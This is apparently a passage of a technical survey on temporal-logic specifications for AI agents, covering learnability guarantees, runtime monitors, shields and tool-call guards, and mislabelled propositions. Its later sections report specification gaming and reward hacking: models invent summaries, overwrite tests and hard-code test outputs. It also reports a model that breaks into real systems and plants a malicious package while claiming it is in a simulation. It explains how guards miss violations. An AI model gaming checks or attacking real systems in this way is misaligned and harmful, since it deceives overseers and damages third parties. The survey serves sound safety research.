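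Any γ above roughly 0.9988 ranks these two policies correctly. If the careful policy took 10,000 steps in another environment, γ would have to be even closer to 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Alur and colleagues that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards preserves optimal or even near-optimal policies when the environment is unknown. Some methods choose the right policy once their parameters pass a threshold, but *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) points out that this threshold depends on the transition probabilities that the learner is trying to avoid estimating. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) similarly notes that it is unclear in practice how to choose the parameters on which existing optimality guarantees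 depend.

If every run has a fixed maximum length, the designer can drop the discount. The policy then needs the number of remaining steps as an input, because a careful approach that suits step 1 may be too slow at step 95.

### What learning can guarantee

Training relies on a random sample of experience, so no algorithm can guarantee the best policy every time. The usual standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. For any ε and δ the user picks, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because they are unknown.

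Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, determined exactly which LTL formulas allow such a guarantee in every finite MDP. A formula allows it if and only if, for some fixed horizon H, the first H steps of every trace determine whether the formula is true. "The service is healthy at the first two steps" qualifies, with H = 2. "The service is eventually restored" does not, because it could still become true after any number of steps without a restoration. "The agent never wipes the database" also fails to qualify, because the first violation could come at any time.

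Their counterexample is a pair of tiny environments. In terms of the migrating agent, suppose the service hangs and the agent has two recovery commands. At each attempt, one command has a small probability p of restoring the service, and the other has the same probability of permanently wiping the database. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent can try again. Command 1 restores the service in one environment, and command 2 does in the other. The goal is to restore the service eventually. An agent that always uses the right command succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, and an agent that always uses the wrong one never succeeds.

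Until a command has had an effect, the two environments produce identical data. The probability of seeing any effect in N attempts is at most

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

If p is one in a million and the agent makes 10,000 attempts, this probability is about 1 percent. In the other 99 percent of cases, the agent has no information about which command is which.

Guessing cleverly does not help. Under any policy, a command eventually has an effect, and one that restores the service in the first environment wipes the database in the second. The policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to exactly 1. It cannot exceed one half in both, so for any ε below one half it is near-optimal in at most one. An algorithm that has seen no effect must then fail at least half the time in one of the environments. For its overall failure probability to be at most δ, the number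 of samples has to satisfy

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2.3 million samples if p is one in a million, and about 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

The same construction works for every formula without a fixed horizon. Such a formula always has an infinite trace that ends in a repeating loop, and the verdict on that trace can still be reversed after any number of repetitions. Yang and colleagues build an environment in which the agent goes round this loop until, with probability p, one action locks in the verdict and the other reverses it. The bound holds even if the learner may sample any action in any state.

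They also tested existing algorithms on this kind of environment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a near-optimal policy 90 percent of the time. A developer who does not know p therefore cannot tell how good the policy is after a fixed number of samples.

### What a deadline changes

LTLf does not by itself avoid the problem. Its traces are finite, but as *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes, their length is unbounded, so the logic does not fix a horizon. If the agent may keep trying for any number of steps before it stops, "eventually restore the service" is as hard to learn as before. The guarantee holds only if the run has a deadline. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), which measures how far trained policies satisfy formulas vacuously, ends every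 training episode at a fixed step, so every LTLf formula, including F r and G(o → F r), has a verdict by that step. For formulas with a fixed horizon, Yang and colleagues prove that learning is possible by translating the problem into one with rewards over a fixed number of steps, for which a PAC algorithm already existed.

In the example with the two commands, however, the guarantee says little. If the run ends after 100 steps, even the right command restores the service with a probability of only

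1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.0001,

or about once in 10,000 runs. The wrong command never does. The two policies differ by 0.0001, so for ε = 0.01 both count as near-optimal, and an algorithm could meet the standard without collecting any data. The deadline has not helped the agent find the right command. It has made the choice almost irrelevant to the score.

The choice may still matter to the company. With 100 steps per run again, an agent that always uses the wrong command satisfies the requirement "never wipe the database" with probability 0.9999. But if the company runs 10,000 sessions a day, it will lose about one database a day. A per-run guarantee has to be much stricter when there are many runs. An ε below 0.0001 would separate the two commands, but it also raises the number of samples that the theorem allows.

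Extending the deadline also brings the difficulty back. With a million steps per run, the right command succeeds about 63 percent of the time and the wrong one still never does, so the agent must learn which is right to reach a near-optimal policy. This is consistent with the theorem, whose sample bound may depend on the formula and hence on its horizon. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) makes this dependence explicit for a harder problem, in which the agent plays against an opponent. Its bound grows with the seventh power of the horizon, so doubling the deadline multiplies the bound by at least 128. Because this is an upper bound, training may need far fewer samples.

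### Knowing more about the environment

The theorem covers every environment, so one way around it is to rule some out. The simplest way to do this is to assume a lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities. If the developer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a million, then trying a command about 3 million times gives a 95 percent chance of seeing any particular effect it can have. Palasamudram and colleagues cite PAC algorithms that rely on such a limit. But someone has to supply the limit. A cautious limit of one in a billion would require about 3 billion attempts, and a limit set too high could make the guarantee false.

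Other results assume a bound on the *mixing time*, which is roughly how long the starting state affects where the agent is likely to be. One can instead assume a bound on the *expected conditional distance*. For a single agent, this is the smallest average number of steps to the target in successful runs, among the policies most likely to reach it. If this distance is at most L, then by Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of the successful runs take longer than L/ε steps. Cutting every run off at that point therefore lowers the satisfaction probability by at most ε and turns "eventually" into a task with a deadline.

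For the hung service, L is a million, and with ε = 0.01 the cut-off is 100 million steps. The assumption makes learning possible, but learning can still take many steps. Asadi and colleagues show that the distance is at most (1/p<sub>min</sub>)<sup>|S|</sup>, where p<sub>min</sub> is the smallest nonzero transition probability and |S| is the number of states. With ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1, this bound is 10 billion steps, although the true distance may be tiny. They leave better estimates for future work.

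Their result also connects learning with the games of the previous section, since the policies it produces are near-optimal against every opponent. But the opponent has to cooperate during training. If it always made an obviously bad move, the agent would reach its target every time and learn nothing about handling good play.

A developer who knows nothing about the environment can accept a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues that trains for a set amount of time, then returns a policy and the ε guaranteed for it. In the worst case ε is 1, and the developer then knows that the policy has no guarantee.

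The remaining possibility is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general condition under which this works. An objective is continuous here if, for any error, there is a number of steps after which the rest of the run can change the objective's value by at most that error. Discounted rewards meet this condition, but "eventually" does not, because a restoration at step one billion can change its value from 0 to 1. Yalcinkaya and colleagues prove a PAC guarantee for a policy that takes automata as input, also with a discount. Their bound grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999. Moving γ towards 1 to rank policies correctly therefore weakens the bound on training time.

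### Optimal in the end

In May 2026, Palasamudram and colleagues proved a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the transition probabilities and no discount. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least 1/2<sup>k</sup>. Its target is a policy within 1/2<sup>k</sup> of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2<sup>k</sup>. It simulates enough runs to meet this target, estimates a model of the environment and uses the model to compute a policy.

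The assumption may be false in early stages. In the example with the two commands, it becomes true at stage 20, since 1/2<sup>20</sup> is just under one in a million. After that, each stage meets its targets. A finite environment has only finitely many policies that choose one fixed action per state, so there is a positive gap between the best of them and the next best. Once 1/2<sup>k</sup> falls below this gap, a near-optimal policy of this kind must be optimal. The stages' failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy the algorithm produces is therefore optimal.

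This does not contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because nobody knows when that stage has arrived. The timing depends on the smallest transition probability and the gap, both of which are unknown. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound for the gap, but for the two-command example the bound is below 10<sup>−77</sup>, while the actual gap is 1.

In practice, the algorithm can find an optimal policy many stages before it can show that the policy is optimal. On nine standard benchmarks, the policy stopped improving at a median of stage 2. On one of them, the dining philosophers problem, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability began to converge only around stage 16.

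Chang and Bansal followed in October 2026 with an algorithm that converges to the optimum without estimating a model. It is an undiscounted form of Q-learning, a standard method that stores one value for each pair of state and action. With 10,000 states and five actions, it stores about 50,000 values, whereas a full model may need 500 million transition probabilities. On the benchmarks, one version needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best model-based method.

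The proof assumes that the agent cannot stay in any region forever without the run ending. In a region where it can, waiting has the same value as whatever the agent does afterwards. If the algorithm estimates a state's value at 0.7 when it is really 0.5, it also values an action that returns to that state at 0.7, so the error can persist. Discounting would shrink the error with each return, but there is no discount here. If runs have a deadline, including the step number in the state makes the assumption hold, because no state can then occur twice.

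All of these guarantees apply to environments with a finite number of states, and the samples or memory they need grow with that number. A real database server has far too many states, so in practice a neural network has to generalise from the states it has seen to those it has not, and the proofs do not cover that step. The company can still test the trained policy. If 3,000 independent test runs, each with a deadline, contain no violation, the violation rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided that the real servers behave like the copy. This holds however the company trained the policy, but it does not show whether a better policy exists.

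## Checking and blocking an agent's actions as it runs

The company can also check a policy's runs as they happen, whether the policy comes from synthesis or training. *Runtime monitoring* feeds each new step of the trace to the formula's automaton and reports the formula's status on the trace so far. A monitor that can inspect actions before they take effect can also block them.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

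Later steps in a run may change whether the formula is true, so a monitor can give one of four verdicts, based only on the automaton's current state. The formula is *settled true* if the current state and every state reachable from it are accepting, and *settled false* if the current state is dead. Otherwise, it is *true so far* if the current state is accepting and *false so far* if it is not.

For the orderly migration, the verdicts after each step are:

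| Step | F m | ¬d W b | G(o → F r) | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: {} | false so far | true so far | true so far | false so far |
| 2: {b} | false so far | settled true | true so far | false so far |
| 3: {o} | false so far | settled true | false so far | false so far |
| 4: {r, m} | settled true | settled true | true so far | true so far |
| 5: {d} | settled true | settled true | true so far | true so far |

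The fourth verdict, settled false, appears in the run with the early deletion, {}, {d}, {b}, {m}. At step 2, the backup clause and the whole formula both become settled false, so the monitor can raise an alarm then without waiting for the run to end.

The whole migration formula can never become "settled true", because another outage can always follow. The outage clause on its own can never become "settled true" or "settled false". In general, a liveness property is never "settled false", and a safety property is never "false so far".

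Monitoring each clause separately is simpler, but it can miss a conflict between clauses. The earlier example G(b → X c) ∧ G(c → X b) required a check right after every backup and another backup right after every check. After the first backup, the left clause is false so far, since a check can still follow, and the right clause is true so far. But the whole formula is already permanently false, because no finite run that continues from there can satisfy both clauses.

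### What blocking can enforce

A monitor can enforce ¬d W b by blocking every command that would delete the old tables before the agent has made a backup. It needs no model of the environment, and it works for any policy, however badly trained. But it must receive every command, recognise the ones that would delete the tables and block them before they run. The guarantee also depends on no one else being able to delete the tables.

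Blocking cannot make the agent finish the migration. As long as the agent issues no migration command, F m is false so far and the monitor has no action to block. The monitor could refuse to let the agent stop, but the agent could then idle until the clock ends the run. The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a run and aborts it on a violation can enforce only safety properties. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this result as the theoretical limit for its own system.

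Blocking alone cannot enforce even some safety properties. The clause G(o → (r ∨ N r ∨ N N r)) requires the service to be back within two steps of an outage, unless the run ends first. An agent violates it by failing to restore the service, so again there is no command to block. The monitor can prevent the violation only by ending the run in time, which makes the clause true but leaves the service down.

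### Shields and next-action filters

A filter that checks only whether the next action violates the formula may act too late. Suppose the migration tool has a "cutover" command that makes the server delete the old tables two steps later, nobody can cancel the deletion, and a backup takes three steps. If the agent issues the command before starting a backup, the filter allows it because no deletion happens at that step. The deletion will then come before the backup is complete, whatever the agent does.

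A *shield* prevents this by using a model of the environment to forbid actions that could make a violation unavoidable. It considers pairs of an environment state and an automaton state. Starting with all pairs in which the automaton is not dead, it repeatedly removes those from which the agent cannot be sure of staying in the set. With the controllable preimage PreC from synthesis, this is

Safe<sub>0</sub> = the pairs that are not dead, Safe<sub>i+1</sub> = Safe<sub>i</sub> ∩ PreC(Safe<sub>i</sub>)

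In the cutover example, the first round removes the pairs in which the deletion is one step away and the backup needs more than one step. The second round removes those in which the deletion is two steps away and the backup needs more than two. These include the pair that the agent would reach by issuing the command before starting a backup, so the shield forbids doing that. After one step of backup work, the shield allows the command, because the backup can then finish in the same step as the deletion. That satisfies the formula, although a cautious company might not accept it.

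The agent may take any action that keeps it in the safe set, so a shield can protect an agent that is still learning. But if the model omits the delay between the command and the deletion, the shield fails in the same way as the filter.

A shield does not ensure that the agent finishes either. Waiting for one step is usually harmless, so a shield for F m would have to allow it, and again at the next step. De Giacomo and colleagues, in their work on business processes, define a guardrail as a set of admissible strategies rather than permitted actions. Such a set can exclude the strategy of always waiting but include strategies that wait for a limited time. But checking whether the agent's strategy is in the set requires knowing that strategy, and a monitor has only the history so far.

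A deadline makes the problem easier. If the migration must finish within 100 steps and reliably takes ten, a shield can forbid waiting once only ten steps remain. This works if the agent has to take one of the actions still allowed, or if the shield takes one for it.

### Agent-C

Developers of language-model agents rarely have a model of everything their tools can do. But they can easily intervene before an action runs, because the agent acts by writing *tool calls*, each with a function name and arguments, which other software then executes.

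In December 2025, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, presented Agent-C, which checks these calls against temporal rules. For the migrating agent, the backup clause could be

Before(delete(db = x), True, backup(db = y), x == y)

This rule requires every deletion to come after a backup of the same database. The second argument can limit the rule to some deletions, and "True" applies it to all of them. Because the rule compares arguments, a backup of the wrong database does not count. The backup must also be an earlier call than the deletion, whereas ¬d W b allows both in the same step. The rule misses a single call that runs a script containing both commands, so the developer must write a separate rule about scripts to catch it.

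Another operator, After, requires a later call, and Seq requires two calls to occur in a given order. Rules can also refer to the outputs of earlier calls and to the current state of a tool. In a test with a simulated shop, for example, the agent may look up an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into first-order logic. The solver Z3 then searches for a finite continuation that satisfies all the rules together. If Z3 does not find one, Agent-C discards the call. In terms of the four verdicts, Agent-C blocks calls that would make the rules settled false, as well as calls for which Z3 reaches no answer.

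The search covers every continuation that the rules allow, including those the tools could not produce. Agent-C is therefore not a shield in the sense above. Without a rule about the cutover command itself, it would let the agent issue the command too early, because the rules still allow for a later backup to happen in time.

After discarding a call, Agent-C has the model generate another. If it has access to the model's token probabilities, it can resume generation from the function name. With commercial models, it has to prompt the model again. After a fixed number of failures, it drops the call and adds an error message to the model's context. When the model tries to end the session, Z3 checks whether the finished run satisfies the rules. If a required later call is missing, the session ends with an error status, so Agent-C can detect unfinished obligations but cannot make the model fulfil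 them.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. It has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and they added 17 adversarial tasks to each set. Agent-C raised conformance to the policy from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. For open-weight models, average conformance was 38 percent without a guard, 74 percent with a language model as judge, 82 percent with the rule-based system AgentSpec and 100 percent with Agent-C.

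The 100 percent follows largely from the design, since Kamath and colleagues prove that every run Agent-C lets end normally satisfies the rules. The task results are more informative. The share of tasks the agent completed while complying with the policy rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. For the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, it rose from 26 to 53 percent on the shop tasks. On balance, blocking therefore did not reduce the number of tasks these agents completed, probably because Agent-C requests a compliant call to replace the one it discards.

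The proof covers the rules as written. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues call their rule for this a faithful translation, but for gift cards the rule itself only checks that the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card", not that the card exists.

### VIGIL

VIGIL (Li and colleagues, June 2026) monitors agents that use *skills*, which are often third-party packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A skill's documentation may say that the agent must validate a file before passing it on. VIGIL compiles such text into rules, and the operator can add more.

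Their main example is a recorded run in which an agent processes video for a self-driving car. One skill estimates the camera's motion, and another uses the estimate to mark moving objects. The agent validates the final result but never validates the estimate, although the rules require it. Every call looks acceptable on its own. The relevant rule, in the pure-past notation from earlier, is

G((needs-validation(x) ∧ uses(x)) → O validated(x))

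where x stands for a particular file or value. To apply the rule, VIGIL has to recognise that the output of one call is the input of another, and that the later validation concerns a different object.

Before each call, VIGIL turns the run so far into a list of typed events and uses a solver to test each rule against it. If the facts contradict the rule, the solver identifies a set of facts responsible, and VIGIL uses them to identify the offending call. It blocks the call if the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. If a rule requires something to happen later, VIGIL checks it only when the run ends. Because VIGIL tests rules one at a time, whereas Agent-C tests them all together, it could miss a conflict like the one between the backup and check clauses until the run ends.

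On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8 percent of the violations, and 89.6 percent of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 15.8 points above that of the best competing system. It also found confirmed violations in 34 of 216 runs of published skills from companies including NVIDIA and Databricks. These figures measure detection, not what an agent does after VIGIL blocks a call. The solver is deterministic, so it is an unlikely source of the errors. They more likely come from translating documentation into rules and raw calls into events.

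VIGIL also does not record what happens inside an opaque script. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents*, address this for testing by recording the environment as well as the calls. In their example, a script creates a forbidden directory and a later cleanup step removes it, so neither the log nor the final state shows a violation. Their system, RAS-Eval, records only the parts of the environment that the formulas mention, to limit overhead. It then checks the recorded run with a standard LTL tool, treating the run as if it continued forever with no further calls and no change to the environment. RAS-Eval would report the directory, but it does not stop the script.

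### Blocked actions and completed tasks

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing requirements for language-model agents. They searched six databases in May 2026, screened 71 records and read 47 papers in full. They did not register their protocol in advance, and one reviewer did the original screening.

In September, three of the authors screened the results of a repeated search to check that reviewer's decisions. They agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement). But the repeated search returned only 13 of the 38 studies, and all three accepted 11 papers that the review does not include, ten of which had appeared before the original search. The review is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to the field.

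Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a scheme from medical research, to rate the evidence for nine main claims. They rated it "Moderate" for two claims and "Very Low" for seven. "Very Low" means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. All three claims about runtime enforcement received this rating, including the claim of 100 percent conformance, which rests on Agent-C and AgentSpec. Most of the enforcement results come from one or two studies in narrow domains.

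*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) extends shielding to agents for which nobody has a model. Its monitor learns a model from recorded runs. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often one situation follows another. It uses these frequencies to compute the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold. The paper reports a 65.37 percent reduction in unsafe behaviour by a household agent.

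The agent, which used GPT-4o-mini, carried out simulated household tasks. The monitor either halted it or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

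The 65.37 percent is the relative fall from 40.63 to 14.07 percent, and it came from warnings, which the agent could ignore. Warning below 0.9 was better than halting below 0.5 on both measures. Halting below 0.9 prevented most of the remaining unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten.

Wang and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee for the learned model, but it does not cover this experiment. They used 30 recorded runs per task, but their stronger guarantee would need between 530 and about 100,000. The recordings also come from before the monitor was in use, so they do not show how the agent behaves after a warning.

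False alarms are another limitation. In a separate driving test, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3. The review also cites warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds, but at 0.7, the threshold that produced that figure, the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

The review's other main enforcement finding is less encouraging. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) also used τ-bench, with two fairly small open-weight models. In one set-up, the language model that ran the agent also checked each proposed action against the policy. This verifier blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed under 5 percent of tasks both correctly and safely. The table compares this set-up with agents that had no verifier. "Safe" means the agent completed the task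 without any violations.

| Model and domain | No verifier: completed | No verifier: safe | Verifier: completed | Verifier: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe completion (SSR) was already close to zero without a verifier, and with one it stayed the same or rose slightly. These figures do not support Dantas and colleagues' summary of the result, "Enforcement reduces SSR". The agents took other unsafe routes that the verifier failed to stop, but they also took such routes without a verifier, so the results do not show that blocking caused this.

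The 94 percent figure for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop is also less reassuring than it sounds. Sah and colleagues describe it in some places as a share of unsafe proposals and in others as a share of runs. If it is a share of proposals, and each unsafe proposal has the same independent chance of getting through, a run with ten of them has about a 46 percent chance of at least one violation, which is enough to make the run unsafe.

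Blocking did not seem to stop many agents from completing their tasks. Runs with verifier rejections but no other errors succeeded 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.3 percent for runs with neither. A clearer drawback was that agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues suggest replacing part of the verifier with code that checks where the values in a call came from. Agent-C and VIGIL can already express some rules of this kind.

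Agent-C's results on τ-bench look far better, with Qwen3-32B completing 53 percent of the shop tasks in compliance with the policy. But that model is larger and the two studies judge compliance by different rules, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from using a solver instead of a prompted model. Measuring this would require running both kinds of guard on the same agent and auditing every run against the same rules.

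## Whether the propositions match the world

Synthesised policies, trained policies and runtime guards all work from labels. Yang and colleagues define the satisfaction probability as the probability that the *labelled* run satisfies the formula, Pr(L(w) ⊨ φ), where w is the run, L is the labelling function and φ is the formula. If L labels the run incorrectly, this probability can be 1 even when the person who wrote the formula gets none of what they wanted.

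Suppose the company wants b to mean "the data can be restored", but the labelling function makes b true whenever the backup command reports success. The command exports the old tables and pipes the result into a compression program. At step 2 the export fails, the compression program compresses an empty file, and the shell reports success because it checks only the last program's exit status. At step 3 the agent finishes the migration with a script that truncates long customer notes. At step 4 it deletes the old tables. The trace {}, {b}, {m}, {d} satisfies F m ∧ (¬d W b) ∧ G(o → F r), even though the full notes are lost. If b had the meaning the company wanted, step 2 would be {} and the backup clause, ¬d W b, would be false.

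A better shell script fixes this case, but labels can go wrong in ways that need different remedies. A detector may err at random. A proxy may be right most of the time but fail once an agent optimises for it. A word like "harm" may have no definition precise enough to make a label right or wrong.

### Detectors that err at random

Suppose that the labelling function mislabels a step with probability 0.1 percent, independently of the other steps. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one error is

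1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63.

To bring this down to 1 percent, the error rate per step would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

A missed backup need not change the verdict, because the agent can make another. But a single false report of a backup (b) moves the automaton for ¬d W b from "guarded" to "free", where it stays for the rest of the run. If the detector makes this error with a probability of 0.1 percent at each step, then after 1,000 steps without a real backup there is a 63 percent chance that the clause no longer protects anything.

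Rare events make this worse. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not there is a machine. But when the sensor reports a machine, the probability that one is there is only 65 percent, because the robot can get a false detection in any of the 106 empty cells. If a backup finishes at one step in 1,000, only about 9 percent of the completions reported by an equally accurate detector are real.

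When a classifier's error rates are known, we can calculate their effect on whether a system satisfies a formula. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Murray, 2021) starts from the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes each class for each other class. Combining the matrix with the controller gives a Markov chain, which is used to calculate the probability that the system satisfies an LTL formula, given the true state of the environment. The paper's example is a car and a pedestrian on a sidewalk. The probability applies to the actual environment, not only to the classifier's labels, but it relies on average error rates that may not hold on a particular road.

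An agent can also take the uncertainty into account as it acts. In the method of Parac and colleagues, the agent learns a reward machine from noisy traces and keeps a probability for each of the machine's states, which its policy takes as input. The agent solved all three navigation tasks when 90 percent of the noisy detections were right. At 80 percent, it did worse on the hardest task, visiting four places in order. An earlier method that trusts every label did well on that task without noise but failed to converge with noise.

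When detections were 80 percent accurate, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of seeing a successful run without a labelling error shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. If each of five detections is independently right with probability 0.8, all five are right about a third of the time.

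In one test where every relevant sensor was noisy, agents with a learned reward machine did better than agents with the correct, handwritten one. The correct machine accepts as soon as the robot appears to have coffee and be in the office, so at every step there was a small chance that two false detections would end the run. The learned machine was less sensitive to false detections. A specification that is correct for perfect labels may therefore not be the best choice when labels are noisy.

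### Errors that repeat

The calculation of 63 percent assumes independent errors, but real detectors tend to repeat their mistakes. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to a certain cell containing gold. If it treats repeated digs there as independent, the probability it calculates of having found gold after k digs is 1 − 0.7<sup>k</sup>, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The correct probability stays at 0.3, because either all the digs in that cell yield gold or none do.

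The trained agents acted on these false beliefs. The mining robot repeatedly dug at the same cell. A cleaning robot meant to make sure the kitchen was clean often stayed in the foyer, where its belief that the chores were already done rose with every step. Another agent, which treated its best guess about each proposition as a fact, often reversed through a red light because its only camera faced forwards.

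Li and colleagues got much better results by training a network to predict the automaton's state from the whole history, so that it could learn which errors occur together. The resulting agent performed nearly as well as one with perfect labels. But training the network requires true labels, which a company may not have.

Both studies also give the agent some access to the true outcome. Li and colleagues give it correct rewards during training. Parac and colleagues base rewards on the agent's beliefs, which rest on the noisy labels, but the agent also receives accurate information about when a run has ended and whether it succeeded. It uses this information to decide when to relearn its reward machine. If faulty labels determine the reward and nothing corrects them, the agent has an incentive to find their errors.

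### Proxies under optimisation

A label's error rate depends on the operator's behaviour as well as on the detector. Suppose the label "backup made" is wrong in one run in 1,000 when a careful human is the operator. If the detector gives the same label to an empty archive, which takes a tenth as long to make as a real one, an agent rewarded for speed may end up producing empty archives in every run. The label would then be wrong in every run, even with the same detector.

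Researchers call this *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly. In 2017, DeepMind released the AI Safety Gridworlds, small environments that score an agent on the reward it observes and on a safety measure hidden from it.

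*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turns these gridworlds into text. Without any training on the tasks, frontier language models got high visible rewards in several environments while failing the hidden objective. In one environment they did well on the hidden objective, but only because they misunderstood the situation. Further reinforcement learning, on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did not help. The models settled on a strategy that earned reward early and never found the safe one.

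Language models also game more ordinary tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests for this in eight settings. In one, the model must summarise articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of the missing article. In another, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. "Summary submitted" and "quota met" would both be true in the trace.

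Every frontier model they tested, most of them from 2025, did this at least sometimes in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later models gamed their specifications 32 to 170 percent more often, as one would expect if optimisation makes proxies diverge from their targets. But the earlier models were also worse at the tasks and sometimes could not get far enough to cheat. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of its environment reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

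For coding agents, the usual proxy for "the program works" is "the tests pass". *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of each feature, then ran hidden tests that combine the features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test uses both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was at most 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines, but up to 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. Instead of a working compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their expected outputs.

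Zhao and colleagues count any such gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. A program can pass simple tests and fail combined ones because it has bugs. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill. Whether the cause is hacking or bugs matters less to someone relying on the label "tests pass" to show that the program works, since in both cases the tests passed and the program didn't work.

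An agent can also change the labelling function itself. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists earlier reports of models that overwrote unit tests, patched the scoring function or ended a program early to get a passing score. The models the paper itself studied left the verifier alone and produced answers that met its criteria without the reasoning the task was meant to require. File permissions can stop the migrating agent from editing the script that checks for backups, but they can't stop it from passing the check with an empty archive.

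### Labelling a target as simulated

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's live database.

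Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed each of its tool outputs, separately and without context, to fresh instances of the same model, which judged 79 percent of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence this way in about 1 percent of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72 percent and did not address whether the system was real in the rest.

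One can read this as a labelling failure. Suppose the rule is G(a → s), where a means "the agent attacks a system" and s means "the system is simulated". If the model's own reasoning determines the label for s, nearly every step satisfies the rule even when the agent is attacking real companies. This reading is only an illustration, because no temporal formula governed the exercise and Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

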